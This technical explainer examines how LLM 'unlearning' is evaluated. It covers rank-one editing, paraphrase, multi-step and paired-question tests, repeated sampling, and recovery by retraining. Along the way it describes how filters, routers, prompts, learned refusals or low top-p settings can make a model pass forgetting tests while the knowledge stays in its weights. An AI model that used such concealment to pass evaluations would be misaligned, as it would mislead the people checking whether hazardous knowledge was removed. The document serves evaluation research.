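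The calculation relies on how a language model seems to recall facts. For each token, every layer receives and updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. As the model processes "Stephen King", information about him collects in the hidden state of the name's last token. Part of each layer, called the MLP, then adds attributes of the subject. It computes a long list of activations, k, and multiplies it by the down-projection matrix W to get an output, v = Wk, which it adds to the hidden state. Researchers often describe k as a key and v as the value it retrieves.

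ROCR edits W so that King's key retrieves a different value:

1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and average the keys at the last token of the name. Call the result k_f. The original matrix turns this into v_f = Wk_f.
2. Average the hidden states for King, h_f, and for Donald Trump, h_t, in the same way. The new value is v_r = v_f + (h_t − h_f). Because the layer adds its output to the hidden state, this value moves King's hidden state to where Trump's would be.
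3. Find a change to W that makes k_f retrieve v_r and has no effect on other subjects.

For the third step, Ye and colleagues collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, whose outputs should stay the same. They then compute a projection matrix, P, which keeps only the part of a key lying in directions that none of these preserved keys use. Mathematicians call the set of such directions a null space. For any preserved key k, Pk = 0. They minimize

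‖(W + ΔP)k_f − v_r‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

where the first term makes the redirection accurate and the second keeps the change small. The solution is

Δ = (h_t − h_f) k_fᵀP (k_f k_fᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, and the new matrix is W + Δ. The formula becomes simpler if q stands for k_fᵀPk_f, which is the squared length of the part of King's key that the preserved keys don't use. A standard identity for inverting matrices then gives

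Δ = (h_t − h_f)(Pk_f)ᵀ / (1 + q)

This is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. When any key k reaches the edited layer, the output changes by

Δk = (h_t − h_f) × (k_fᵀPk) / (1 + q)

The fraction measures how closely the incoming key resembles King's in the unused directions. It is zero for the preserved keys, so their outputs don't change. For King's key, it is q/(1 + q). If q is 9, the output moves 90 per cent of the way to its target. If King's key lies almost entirely in directions that other subjects also use, q is close to zero and the output barely moves.

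The edit therefore detects King and then adds "Trump minus King". This works only because the earlier layers still recognize King. It also depends on his name, so a question about "the man who wrote *Carrie*" might not produce a key similar enough to trigger the redirection.

One edit takes 21 seconds on a single graphics processor, while DPO takes up to 40 minutes. The edited model's replies can be strangely consistent with the replacement. With Trump as the replacement, the model gives the first name of King's father as "Fred", the name of Trump's father, instead of Donald. With Apple's chief executive Tim Cook, the replies refer to "Stephen Cook" and state that he is not a novelist. With the video game Minecraft, the model gives King's first novel as *Minecraft: The Island*.

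### The same fact in four formats

Ye and colleagues built their benchmark, ORT, by extending RWKU. It covers the same 200 famous people and tests each fact in more than one format. ORT takes *direct questions* and *fill-in-the-blank* sentences from RWKU and adds two new formats. Each fill-in-the-blank item has a *multiple-choice* version, which the model answers with the letter of the right option. Each direct question has a *spelling* version, which the model answers one character at a time. Ye and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to convert the original items into the new formats. ORT has 12,294 items about the people to forget and 22,758 about what the model should retain.

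The new formats express the same knowledge in different tokens. Suppose training has made "1947" unlikely after a question about King's birth. A multiple-choice answer might be "A", whose probability the training did not target, and a spelled-out name breaks into tokens that may never have appeared in the training data.

The score is the probability that the model gives the right answer, averaged over the first 100 people, with a separate unlearning run for each person. Each cell shows the forget score, which should be low, followed by the retain score, which should be high. These are the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct, in per cent:

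| | Direct question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.1 / 58.9 | 77.5 / 80.8 | 71.5 / 60.7 | 42.5 / 43.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 / 53.9 | 39.5 / 63.8 | 57.2 / 55.7 | 36.3 / 41.8 |
| Negative preference optimization | 24.5 / 55.1 | 36.1 / 63.6 | 57.5 / 56.5 | 35.1 / 41.3 |
| Refusal tuning | 19.3 / 30.5 | 51.1 / 57.3 | 67.4 / 57.5 | 34.3 / 37.6 |
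| DPO with a refusal | 23.5 / 39.4 | 56.3 / 64.3 | 68.3 / 60.0 | 37.5 / 41.0 |
| ROCR | 13.1 / 56.8 | 31.3 / 74.5 | 54.0 / 58.8 | 30.3 / 42.8 |

Refusal tuning lowered the probability of the right answer by 58 per cent on direct questions but by under 6 per cent on multiple choice. The training used direct questions, and the model seems to have learned to refuse that kind of question more than to respond differently to the person it was meant to forget. Refusal tuning also nearly halved the retain score on direct questions, because the model sometimes refused to answer about other people. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization train on ordinary text, so they depend less on the question format, but they too have much less effect on multiple choice and spelling.

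ROCR has the lowest forget score in every column and usually the highest retain score. Its advantage is largest on direct questions, where it also lowers the retain score by only two points. But on multiple choice, the correct option still has an average probability of 54 per cent. If the model had no access to facts about King and treated him as Trump, none of the options for his first novel should be much more probable than the others.

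That suggests the edited model can still use some of what it knew, but ORT doesn't show how much. It has no retrained model for comparison, and a model that knew nothing about King could score well above 25 per cent if some wrong options were easy to rule out.

The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct are less one-sided:

| | Direct question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
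| Original model | 64.0 / 69.8 | 73.5 / 77.3 | 68.2 / 56.6 | 27.4 / 26.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.8 / 58.5 | 43.2 / 65.0 | 66.1 / 55.9 | 12.4 / 15.7 |
| Negative preference optimization | 30.0 / 50.7 | 33.0 / 52.9 | 65.8 / 56.2 | 5.6 / 7.6 |
| Refusal tuning | 42.8 / 60.4 | 55.5 / 50.0 | 60.4 / 49.7 | 28.3 / 28.8 |
| DPO with a refusal | 40.8 / 58.8 | 45.5 / 54.9 | 60.8 / 50.4 | 13.3 / 14.6 |
| ROCR | 26.3 / 64.7 | 40.5 / 72.4 | 55.5 / 55.5 | 21.3 / 27.7 |

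Negative preference optimization gets a better forget score than ROCR on fill-in-the-blank items, and three methods do on spelling items. Those three also made the model much worse at spelling items in the retain set. After negative preference optimization, the probability it gives the right answer on those items falls from 26.8 per cent to 7.6. The model seems to have become bad at spelling out answers in general, which lowers the forget score whether or not it has forgotten King.

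### What stays in the weights

ROCR changes only a small part of the model. In Llama3-8B, one down-projection matrix has about 59 million weights (4,096 by 14,336), or 0.7 per cent of the total. The main experiments edit this matrix in layers 4, 5 and 6, about 2.2 per cent of the weights. The change to each matrix is the product of one column and one row, so 18,432 numbers specify it. At most, the edit overwrites what each of the three matrices stored along a single direction. It leaves intact everything that the other layers held about King's novels, his pseudonym and his childhood in Maine.

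Ye and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the old knowledge remains and the new knowledge competes with it. They tried four replacement people of varying fame, and the more famous the replacement, the lower the forget score tended to be. Trump worked better than Augustin Chaho, the most obscure of the four. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has more facts about a famous person with which to override the original ones. If the edit had deleted the facts about King, there would be nothing to override, and the replacement's fame should matter little.

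A version of ROCR that redirects to random noise provides similar evidence. It is slightly less effective than the standard version, possibly because, according to the paper, it blocks the old facts without supplying others. Another version, which redirects to a refusal, does better than standard ROCR on some tasks, but its results depend more on the format of the question.

Ye and colleagues assume that an attacker can send the model questions but can't see its weights, and they ran no recovery test. Someone with the original matrices could undo the edit by subtraction, and recovery may be possible even without them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studies malicious edits that replace one fact with another, and restores a model's original outputs using only the edited weights. The technique splits an edited matrix into components of different strengths and rebuilds it without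 the strongest, which tend to contain the edit. ROCR's edits are also rank-one changes, but they are restricted to unused directions, which might make them harder to isolate.

### Knowledge editing as unlearning

ROCR borrows much of its mathematics from knowledge editing, which tries to correct or update individual facts in a model. For example, an edit might change the model's answer to "Who is the president of the USA?" after an election. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such methods could compete with unlearning methods if they replaced the original fact with a refusal.

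They tested five editing methods. ROME locates a matrix that seems to store the fact and makes a small change to it. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds the null-space restriction that ROCR also uses. GRACE and WISE store edits in an added memory, which is a codebook in GRACE and a separate set of weights in WISE. Both methods are meant for models that need new edits for as long as they are in use.

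The comparison covers four unlearning methods. Two of them, gradient ascent and DPO, appeared in earlier experiments. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and KL minimization instead keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

The researchers used 40 questions from TOFU's collection of real-world facts, which the models had learned in their original training, and 20 questions about PISTOL's invented contracts, which the models had learned through fine-tuning. To combine forgetting and retention, they compute

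score = 1 − F + R

where F and R are, as in LUNAR's deviation score, the word overlaps on forget and retain questions. A perfect result is 2. A score near 1 usually means that the model either forgot nothing or stopped working altogether. These figures follow from the paper's rounded results:

| | Real facts, Llama2-7B | Real facts, Mistral-7B | Contracts, Llama2-7B | Contracts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
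| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| KL minimization | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| DPO with a refusal | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| GRACE | 1.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

*Editing as Unlearning* concludes that editing is a strong option, especially for knowledge from the original training. The results on Llama2-7B support this conclusion. AlphaEdit cut the overlap with the stored answers to 0.08 on forget questions and kept it at 0.69 on retain questions, much better than every unlearning method. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit only matched DPO, and gradient difference beat both. For the contracts, an unlearning method did best on both models. Gradient difference has an advantage, though, because it trains on the retain set and the editing methods don't.

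ROME and MEMIT initially did too much damage to be useful. After 40 edits, Llama2-7B's replies to retain questions had almost no words in common with the right answers. Joining several forget questions into one long question, with a single refusal as the answer, solved this. With 80 questions merged into 16, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, almost the same as AlphaEdit and slightly above gradient difference at 1.60. Ordinary editing can't merge questions this way because each corrected fact needs its own answer rather than a shared refusal.

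The replies also vary in quality. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago". The researchers improved the replies by first having the model write a refusal suited to each question, then editing it to give that refusal. Twenty people then rated how trustworthy the replies were and how well they fitted the question. WISE received the highest ratings on both, around 3 out of 5.

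None of this tests for deletion. The paper describes a refusal as equivalent to an empty answer, and its formal definition of unlearning requires only that the model's output on a forget question differ from the original answer. "204 years ago" satisfies that definition, as would any other wrong answer. The paper's four metrics are all based on answers, and cover word overlap, probability and the ranking of the right tokens. GRACE and WISE are unlikely to delete the old answer, because both store the new one in an added memory and don't need to erase the original.

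Some of the edits depend heavily on the question's wording, even by answer-based scores. When GPT-4 rephrased the forget questions about real facts, the overlap between Llama2-7B's replies and the stored answers rose from 0.28 to 0.46 with WISE and from 0.36 to 0.52 with DPO. AlphaEdit was the most robust, but its overlap still rose from 0.08 to 0.14.

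## Asking for the same knowledge in other ways

Rewording a question is the simplest way to test whether a model has lost a fact or has only stopped giving it in response to one wording. ORT goes further by changing the format of the answer, and forced-choice questions prevent the model from declining to answer. An evaluator can also ask about two subjects at once, ask a question that requires linking the fact to a chain of others, repeat the same question a hundred times, or test the model on new text derived from the forget set. Each approach catches only some substitutes.

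### Two subjects in one prompt

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82 per cent used separate forget and retain questions. They argued that this separation favours any method that works as a classifier, because every test question clearly belongs to one set or the other. To test methods without this separation, they joined TOFU questions in pairs.

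One pair of questions asks for the author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on a certain day in 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, in the forget set) and the author born in Accra, Ghana, on a certain day in 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, in the retain set). A retrained model named Ampomah correctly but described Abilov only as a writer of historical fiction, which is wrong. A model trained with DPO to refuse replied, "I'm not sure I can help with that." Liu and colleagues' system corrupts a question's embeddings if a classifier flags the question, but the classifier didn't flag this pair, and the system named both authors.

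Neither system gave the mixed answer that the retrained model gave, because each treated the whole prompt as either forbidden or allowed. Across all the pairs, both usually treated the prompt as forbidden, so their answers to the retain questions became much worse. Gradient ascent answered retain questions about as well in pairs as alone, although its answers were worse to begin with. It had looked like the weakest of the three methods on TOFU's separate questions.

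Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a benchmark called BLUR, which has combined questions for TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and Harry Potter. One prompt asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. For each retain question, they measure how many words of the original model's answer appear in the unlearned model's answer, first with the question alone and then with the combined prompt.

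| Word overlap with the original model's retain answer | Retain question alone | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Harry Potter, negative preference optimization | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| RWKU, negative preference optimization | 0.19 | 0.05 |

These falls probably overstate the damage. A model may phrase an answer differently when it has two questions to answer, and the results don't include the original model's own overlap when it answers the combined prompt. In one example, when asked only for Euler's theorem in number theory, the original model answers with a statement about a prime number p and an integer a. When the same question follows one about norovirus, it answers with a statement about an integer n and its distinct prime factors. The two answers have few words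 in common.

A single question can also involve both medical and dangerous knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but it is also botulinum toxin, which someone could use as a weapon, so they say it is unclear whether an unlearned model should answer.

A related test adds a word from the forget set to a harmless question. Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's training documents. Across all of MMLU, the original Zephyr-7B lost 12 points and the same model after RMU lost 27, which left it close to guessing. On college biology, the losses were 2 and 20 points. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every category they tested.

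BLUR repeats this test with a longer list of words. RMU's accuracy fell from 61 to 50 per cent, while the scores for gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and SCRUB changed by at most about two points, mostly upward. Hu and colleagues suggest that these three methods make the inserted word improbable, which rules out a wrong option. RMU appears to react to the word itself, even when the word is irrelevant to the question.

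Paired questions work well for detecting a router, filter or learned refusal that makes one decision for the entire prompt. But BLUR's pairs are consecutive numbered questions, so a developer could split the prompt at the numbers and check each question separately. Redirection might pass even without splitting the prompt. ROCR changes the output when the model reaches Stephen King's name, so a paired question about another author could still get a normal answer.

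### Questions that take several steps

Answering "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one step, from the book to its author. Answering "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" takes two, because the model has to identify the book first. The second question contains neither the book's title nor the author's name.

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate such questions automatically from what the model knows before unlearning. Starting with a name such as Stephen King, they ask the model for facts and convert its answers into triples such as (*The Shining*, written by, Stephen King). They then ask about the people and things in those triples, building a network of connected facts. Each path through the network can become a question of one, two or three steps. For some questions, they also replace a name with an alias such as "Stephen Edwin King".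 Building the network takes between 228 and 1,942 model calls per person, but evaluators can reuse it for every unlearning method.

They tested 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the famous people in RWKU. The table gives the percentage of forget questions that each model answered correctly, so lower is better. ULD is the method from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*.

| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
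|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Average of the 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| DPO with a refusal | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| Negative preference optimization | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Prompt only | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| ULD | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |

The unlearned models do better on questions with more steps, even though the original model does worse. Their average accuracy rises from 20 per cent of the original model's on one-step questions to 40 per cent on three-step questions. Replacing a name in the middle of a two-step question with an alias adds 2.4 points. Asking the model to work through the steps one by one makes almost no difference.

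Shah and colleagues suggest that multi-step questions use pathways in the model that unlearning doesn't disrupt. They used Patchscopes, a technique that translates a model's activations into words, to find the layer at which the answer appears. For a direct question about the author of *The Shining*, the answer appeared mainly in the middle layers. For the two-step version, the book appeared in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. If unlearning mostly disrupts the middle layers, it might not stop the author's name from appearing later.

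This evidence comes from the original model, though. They did not check which routes survived in the unlearned models, and they call their account only a "candidate explanation". It also can't explain their result for the prompt-only method, which leaves every weight and route intact. That method's accuracy still rises by about 14 points between one and three steps, the same as the average rise, so part of the effect must have another cause. Perhaps a longer question contains fewer signs that it is about the person the model should forget. Some answers may also be easier to guess, but the study has no retrained model for measuring how often that happens.

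The same row shows how little the test reveals about deletion. An unchanged model with a prompt placed in front of it has the second-lowest accuracy at every length. It does worse on nearby facts that it should keep, with 34.2 per cent accuracy on facts one step away from the forgotten ones, compared with an average of 61.7 per cent over the 12 methods. A developer who wanted to hide knowledge behind a prompt would have to reduce that damage, but wouldn't have to remove anything from the weights.

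An output filter might also do well, because the right answer to the Jack Torrance question contains King's name. The filter would be easier to detect with a two-step question, such as which town the author of *The Shining* grew up in, because neither the question nor its answer contains the name.

### A score for the surrounding facts

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) takes its facts from public databases, mostly Wikidata, not from the model's own statements. For each fact to be forgotten, it includes direct questions, paraphrases, inverse questions and questions that take two or three steps to answer. An inverse question might give the model a capital and ask for the country. The unlearning data contains only direct questions. The retain facts are more than three steps from the forgotten answer in the database, so that the model can't use them to work out a forgotten fact.

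Their connectivity score averages ROUGE-L recall over the neighbouring questions, meaning the paraphrases, inverse questions and multi-step questions. With N for that set of questions, y for the right answer to each and ŷ for the model's reply,

connectivity = (1/|N|) × Σ ROUGE-L recall(ŷ, y)

They report the change in this score after unlearning and take a larger fall to mean deeper removal. The change is −0.18 for negative preference optimization and −0.52 for NEDS, their own method. NEDS adds ordinary training on related facts to negative preference optimization, so that the model loses the target fact but keeps the related ones.

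The formula still measures only the words in replies, so it can't support Dahal and colleagues' claim that the score distinguishes erasure from refusal and that NEDS therefore removes the knowledge instead of hiding it.

Their prompt-only baseline shows this. The next table gives one minus ROUGE-L recall on the forget questions for Llama-3-8B, so a higher score means the reply contains fewer words of the right answer. The retain column gives ordinary ROUGE-L recall.

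| | Direct | Paraphrase | Inverse | Multi-step | Retain facts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 | 0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 | 0 |
| Prompt only | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 | 0.715 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0 |

By the connectivity score's definition, the prompt's figures imply a fall of at least 0.58, more than the 0.52 reported for NEDS, so an unchanged model can evidently look deeply unlearned. (NEDS's own figures imply a fall of at least 0.63, so the paper's numbers are inconsistent.)

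NEDS improves on the prompt by keeping far more of the retain facts and never refusing. But in an appendix, Dahal and colleagues report that the average probability of the answers to direct forget questions falls only from 0.943 to 0.786 with NEDS. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the knowledge is gone.

### Asking a hundred times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, so the same question gets the same reply every time. Deployed systems usually choose tokens at random, weighted by probability, so a user may still see a reply that greedy decoding never produces. Someone who wants the information can improve their chances by asking repeatedly.

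Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this risk by generating k replies to a question and keeping the one that gives away the most. If S₁ to S_k are the replies' scores, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one,

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, ..., S_k) ]

where E is the average over repeated runs. The evaluator can use any score for the individual replies. If a reply simply leaks or doesn't, with probability p each time, all k replies miss with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

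leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the chance that a single reply leaks the knowledge, is 2 per cent. The model would probably pass a greedy test of forgetting. But the chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent after 10 replies, about half after 35, and 87 per cent (1 − 0.98^100) after 100.

Generating k replies once would give a noisy estimate. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead generate n = 200 for each question and average over every possible group of k. If c of the n replies leak, the estimate is

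1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The fraction is the share of groups that contain no leak.

They applied this to a one-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned on TOFU. A separate model judged whether each reply implied the stored answer. The figures are average leak rates in per cent.

| | 1 reply | 8 replies | 32 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
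| Original model | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| Retrained model | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |
| Negative preference optimization | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| LoUK, another unlearning method | 4.9 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 60.2 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

The test is well suited to likelihood suppression and other training that makes an answer improbable but not impossible. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once the model samples the first token of the forgotten answer, it often continues with the rest at high confidence, as we would expect if training had changed only how a reply starts.

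By this measure, the retrained model leaks too, although it never saw the forgotten authors, because it can guess the answer given enough attempts. A leak therefore doesn't prove that the model had stored the answer. The same thing happens with a BBC article in MUSE about a Polish bus operator renumbering its route 666 to Hel. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model answers with meaningless codes, but at least one of 64 sampled replies gives the right number, 669.

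RULE shows how this affects the ranking of methods. It repeatedly samples replies during unlearning, adds those that leak to the forget set, and trains on the larger set. The resulting model reveals the answer in 4.1 per cent of cases after 128 attempts, compared with 62.2 per cent for the retrained model. This is good protection against a persistent user, but it is suspicious as a sign of deletion, because a model that only lacked the information would guess right much more often. RULE has probably taught the model to avoid the right answers.

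Decoding settings can also hide leaks. Top-p, a common setting, limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. With top-p at 0.2, the leak rate on TOFU barely rose as Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the question, even at a high temperature, which evens out the probabilities. A provider could therefore hide leaks by choosing a low top-p without changing the weights, but anyone who had the weights could raise top-p again.

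Repeated sampling can't expose a system that has no chance of leaking. A filter that catches the question every time would pass the test, and so would a model damaged enough to write nonsense. On WMDP's biology questions, a model trained with negative preference optimization stayed at 26 per cent accuracy, about the level of guessing, however many samples were taken. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time, and when given no options it wrote gibberish.

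### Text derived from the forget set

A copyright holder might expect a model that has forgotten a novel to become worse at predicting fan fiction about it, even though the fan fiction is worded differently. Questions about the novel's plot wouldn't measure that. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) build test sets for such wider effects and use them to check the unlearning metrics themselves.

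They began with a fantasy novel that came out after Llama-3-8B's original training. They fine-tuned the model on 12 novels, unlearned this one with negative preference optimization, and scored sentences from its fan fiction with a membership inference test. The further a sentence's embedding was from those of the novel's sentences, the less unlearned it appeared on the test. The result is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning data seem to have included the fan fiction. If so, a model retrained without the novel would still have been trained on those sentences.

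Their main method generates new sentences instead:

1. Fine-tune the original model on the forget set, as Eldan and Russinovich did with their reinforced model, to see which text becomes more likely.
2. Starting from each sentence in the forget set, write and repeatedly rephrase a new one. The procedure favours words that the fine-tuned model prefers, and searches for inputs that move the new sentence's embedding away from the forget set.
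3. Keep a new sentence x only if it passes three checks. It must be fluent, lie far enough from its 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set, and have gained enough probability from the fine-tuning.

With P for the original model and P_f for the fine-tuned one, the condition on probability is

P_f(x) − P(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold based on how much the forget set's own sentences gained. A test set needs only about 100 sentences.

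Jia and colleagues used three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B) and three forget sets: the novel, a collection of toxic comments, and WMDP's biology documents. They unlearned each forget set from each model twice, once with negative preference optimization and once with RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models. They scored these with seven metrics, including the text's probability, membership inference and some tests that alter the model or read its inner layers. They called a metric inconsistent if its average on the derived sentences differed from its average on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation.

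The metrics were inconsistent in 61.1 per cent of cases. The derived sentences usually appeared less thoroughly unlearned than the originals. One would expect this pattern from a method that has learned to react only to text resembling the forget set.

The missing reaction doesn't establish that the model still stores the knowledge, however. The procedure looks for sentences far from the forget set, where a metric is most likely to behave differently. The sentences must also be fluent, so a retrained model might assign many of them a fairly high probability. Jia and colleagues have no retrained models to compare with, and they say they aren't proposing a new definition of unlearning. Their results support a narrower warning that success reported on the forget set may not extend to text the model learned to predict from it. They add that a developer who can't publish a dangerous forget set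 could report results only on the derived sentences that make the method look best.

This test should catch a filter that matches names or sentences, but a router that detects the whole subject could pass, because it would send the derived text to the other model too.

### Why better questions are not enough

A sufficiently thorough redirection would pass many of these tests. Suppose that a model processed every mention of Stephen King as Donald Trump. It would answer paraphrased questions about King with facts about Trump, and do the same for questions that depend on a chain of facts passing through King. If a prompt paired King with another author, the model would answer normally about the other author. If we sampled a hundred replies to a question about King, all of them would describe Trump. ROCR's multiple-choice results show that it is not that thorough, but an improved version could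 be, and the facts about King might still be in the weights.

Routing can also adapt to different questions. Thaker and colleagues extended the name-matching filter from *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* to search the questions as well as the replies. It blocked 100 per cent of TOFU's forget questions when 1 or 5 per cent of the authors were to be forgotten, and 99.7 per cent when 10 per cent were. It blocked none of the retain questions and missed only one forget question, where both the question and the answer gave only the author's last name.

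A system that fits its test this closely may fail on anything else. Thaker and colleagues found that Liu and colleagues' first WMDP classifier had relied on the line naming the subject. When that line was removed, it identified only 37 per cent of the questions correctly, which is worse than chance. A classifier trained properly on other WMDP questions still did reasonably well, so the failure was due to poor training and doesn't rule out a good classifier.

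Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep some questions secret, in formats that developers haven't seen. They also want papers to state what kind of user a method should withstand. But they warn that patching each benchmark after it fails leads to a "cat-and-mouse game". Secret questions make a router harder to build, but they can't rule one out. An evaluator has to examine or alter the model itself to find out whether the information is still in it.

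## Testing whether the information is still in the weights

Recovery tests check whether supposedly removed information is still in a model's weights. The evaluator trains the unlearned model a little more, rounds its weights, or reads its internal activations, and sees whether the information turns up. For example, if the model starts answering "Lisbon" when asked where novelist X was born, and neither the extra training nor the rounding supplied that answer, the information must have been in the weights all along, unless the answer was a lucky guess.

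It is hard to ensure that the test doesn't teach the model the information it is meant to detect. Almost any model will answer "Lisbon" after fine-tuning on "X was born in Lisbon". Some researchers have therefore measured relearning time, the number of training steps a model needs before it answers correctly again, because a model should recover a hidden fact faster than it learns a new one. Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps would show that the fact was hidden rather than removed. A developer can also make a model slow to retrain without removing anything.

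### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger's solution is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. If retraining on the king's date also brings back the game's date, the model must already have had the game's date. The test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that are independent, meaning that nobody could realistically work out one from the rest, and split them into five parts of 157.
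2. Apply the unlearning method to all five parts.
3. Retrain the model on the right answers to four parts, which is 628 facts.
4. Test it on the fifth part.

Unlearning uses plain sentences written by GPT-4o, while retraining and testing use four-option multiple-choice questions, so a method can't pass just by blocking one wording. Deeb and Roger run the test twice, holding out a different part of the data each time, and average the results. With 314 test questions, they estimate a margin of error of at most 5.5 percentage points.

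They summarize the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out part after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on the held-out part after the same retraining)

The original model also goes through the retraining because practice with the question format may improve its score. Dividing by its accuracy after retraining accounts for any such improvement.

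A recovery rate of zero is practically impossible, because a model without the information still gets a quarter of the answers right by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model scores 60 per cent after retraining. A model with no information would score 25 per cent, which is a recovery rate of 42 per cent, while a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 53 per cent. Corrected for guessing, as in the forced-choice test, the scores would be 37 per cent for the unlearned model and 47 per cent for the original. About 79 per cent of the knowledge would have come back, somewhat less than the recovery rate suggests.

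### What came back

Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. One contains the years of major twentieth-century events. Another comes from MMLU, whose subjects they sorted into ten categories that share little information. They used four categories for retraining, one for testing and five as the retain set.

The third set comes from WMDP, but its questions overlap too much to use as they are. For example, it includes two slightly different versions of a question about what "grunts" are in the software Covenant. Retraining on one version would teach the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger removed such pairs, along with questions that test a skill, and kept only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

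For a fourth set, they invented names and birth years and fine-tuned the model on them. This set resembles TOFU, which inspired it.

The tests covered gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on random wrong answers. The third method turns each wrong option into a sentence and fine-tunes the model on it. For the question about when the Spanish king's reign began, the options 1971, 1973 and 1978 would each become a false statement. The true year never appears in this training, so its probability falls only because the false years become more probable.

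They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on the retain questions. Gradient difference and RMU clearly reduced accuracy on the forget questions, and training on wrong answers reduced it less. These are the recovery rates after retraining:

| Method | Facts from pretraining | Fine-tuned birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | at least 88% | under 35% |
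| RMU | at least 88% | high |
| Random wrong answers | at least 88% | under 35% |

For facts from pretraining, most of the apparent forgetting was reversible. The methods may have taught the model to avoid the right answer to any question of this kind. If so, retraining on the right answers to 628 questions would also undo the avoidance on the other 157. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

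The facts often came back after retraining even when unlearning included no training to protect the retain set, so the need to protect that set doesn't explain the result. Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong on the historical dates that accuracy on the retain questions dropped to 25 per cent, no better than guessing. The model was then of little use for anything, but after retraining it still scored well on the held-out dates.

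### A model that never knew and a model that was hiding

A recovery test can appear to find information that was never in the weights, or miss information that is still there. Deeb and Roger used the invented birthdays to check for both errors.

To check whether the retraining itself teaches the held-out facts, they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays on four of the five parts. Its highest accuracy on the fifth was 31.2 per cent. That is slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but a small excess is likely when researchers report the best of several training runs. The retraining had taught the model little or nothing about the birthdays in the fifth part.

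We can't run this check on facts from pretraining, because nobody has a Llama 3 that never learned them. Some of the recovered accuracy could come from general knowledge that helps a model eliminate options, especially on MMLU. This is less likely for the historical dates, where the wrong options can be only two or three years from the right one.

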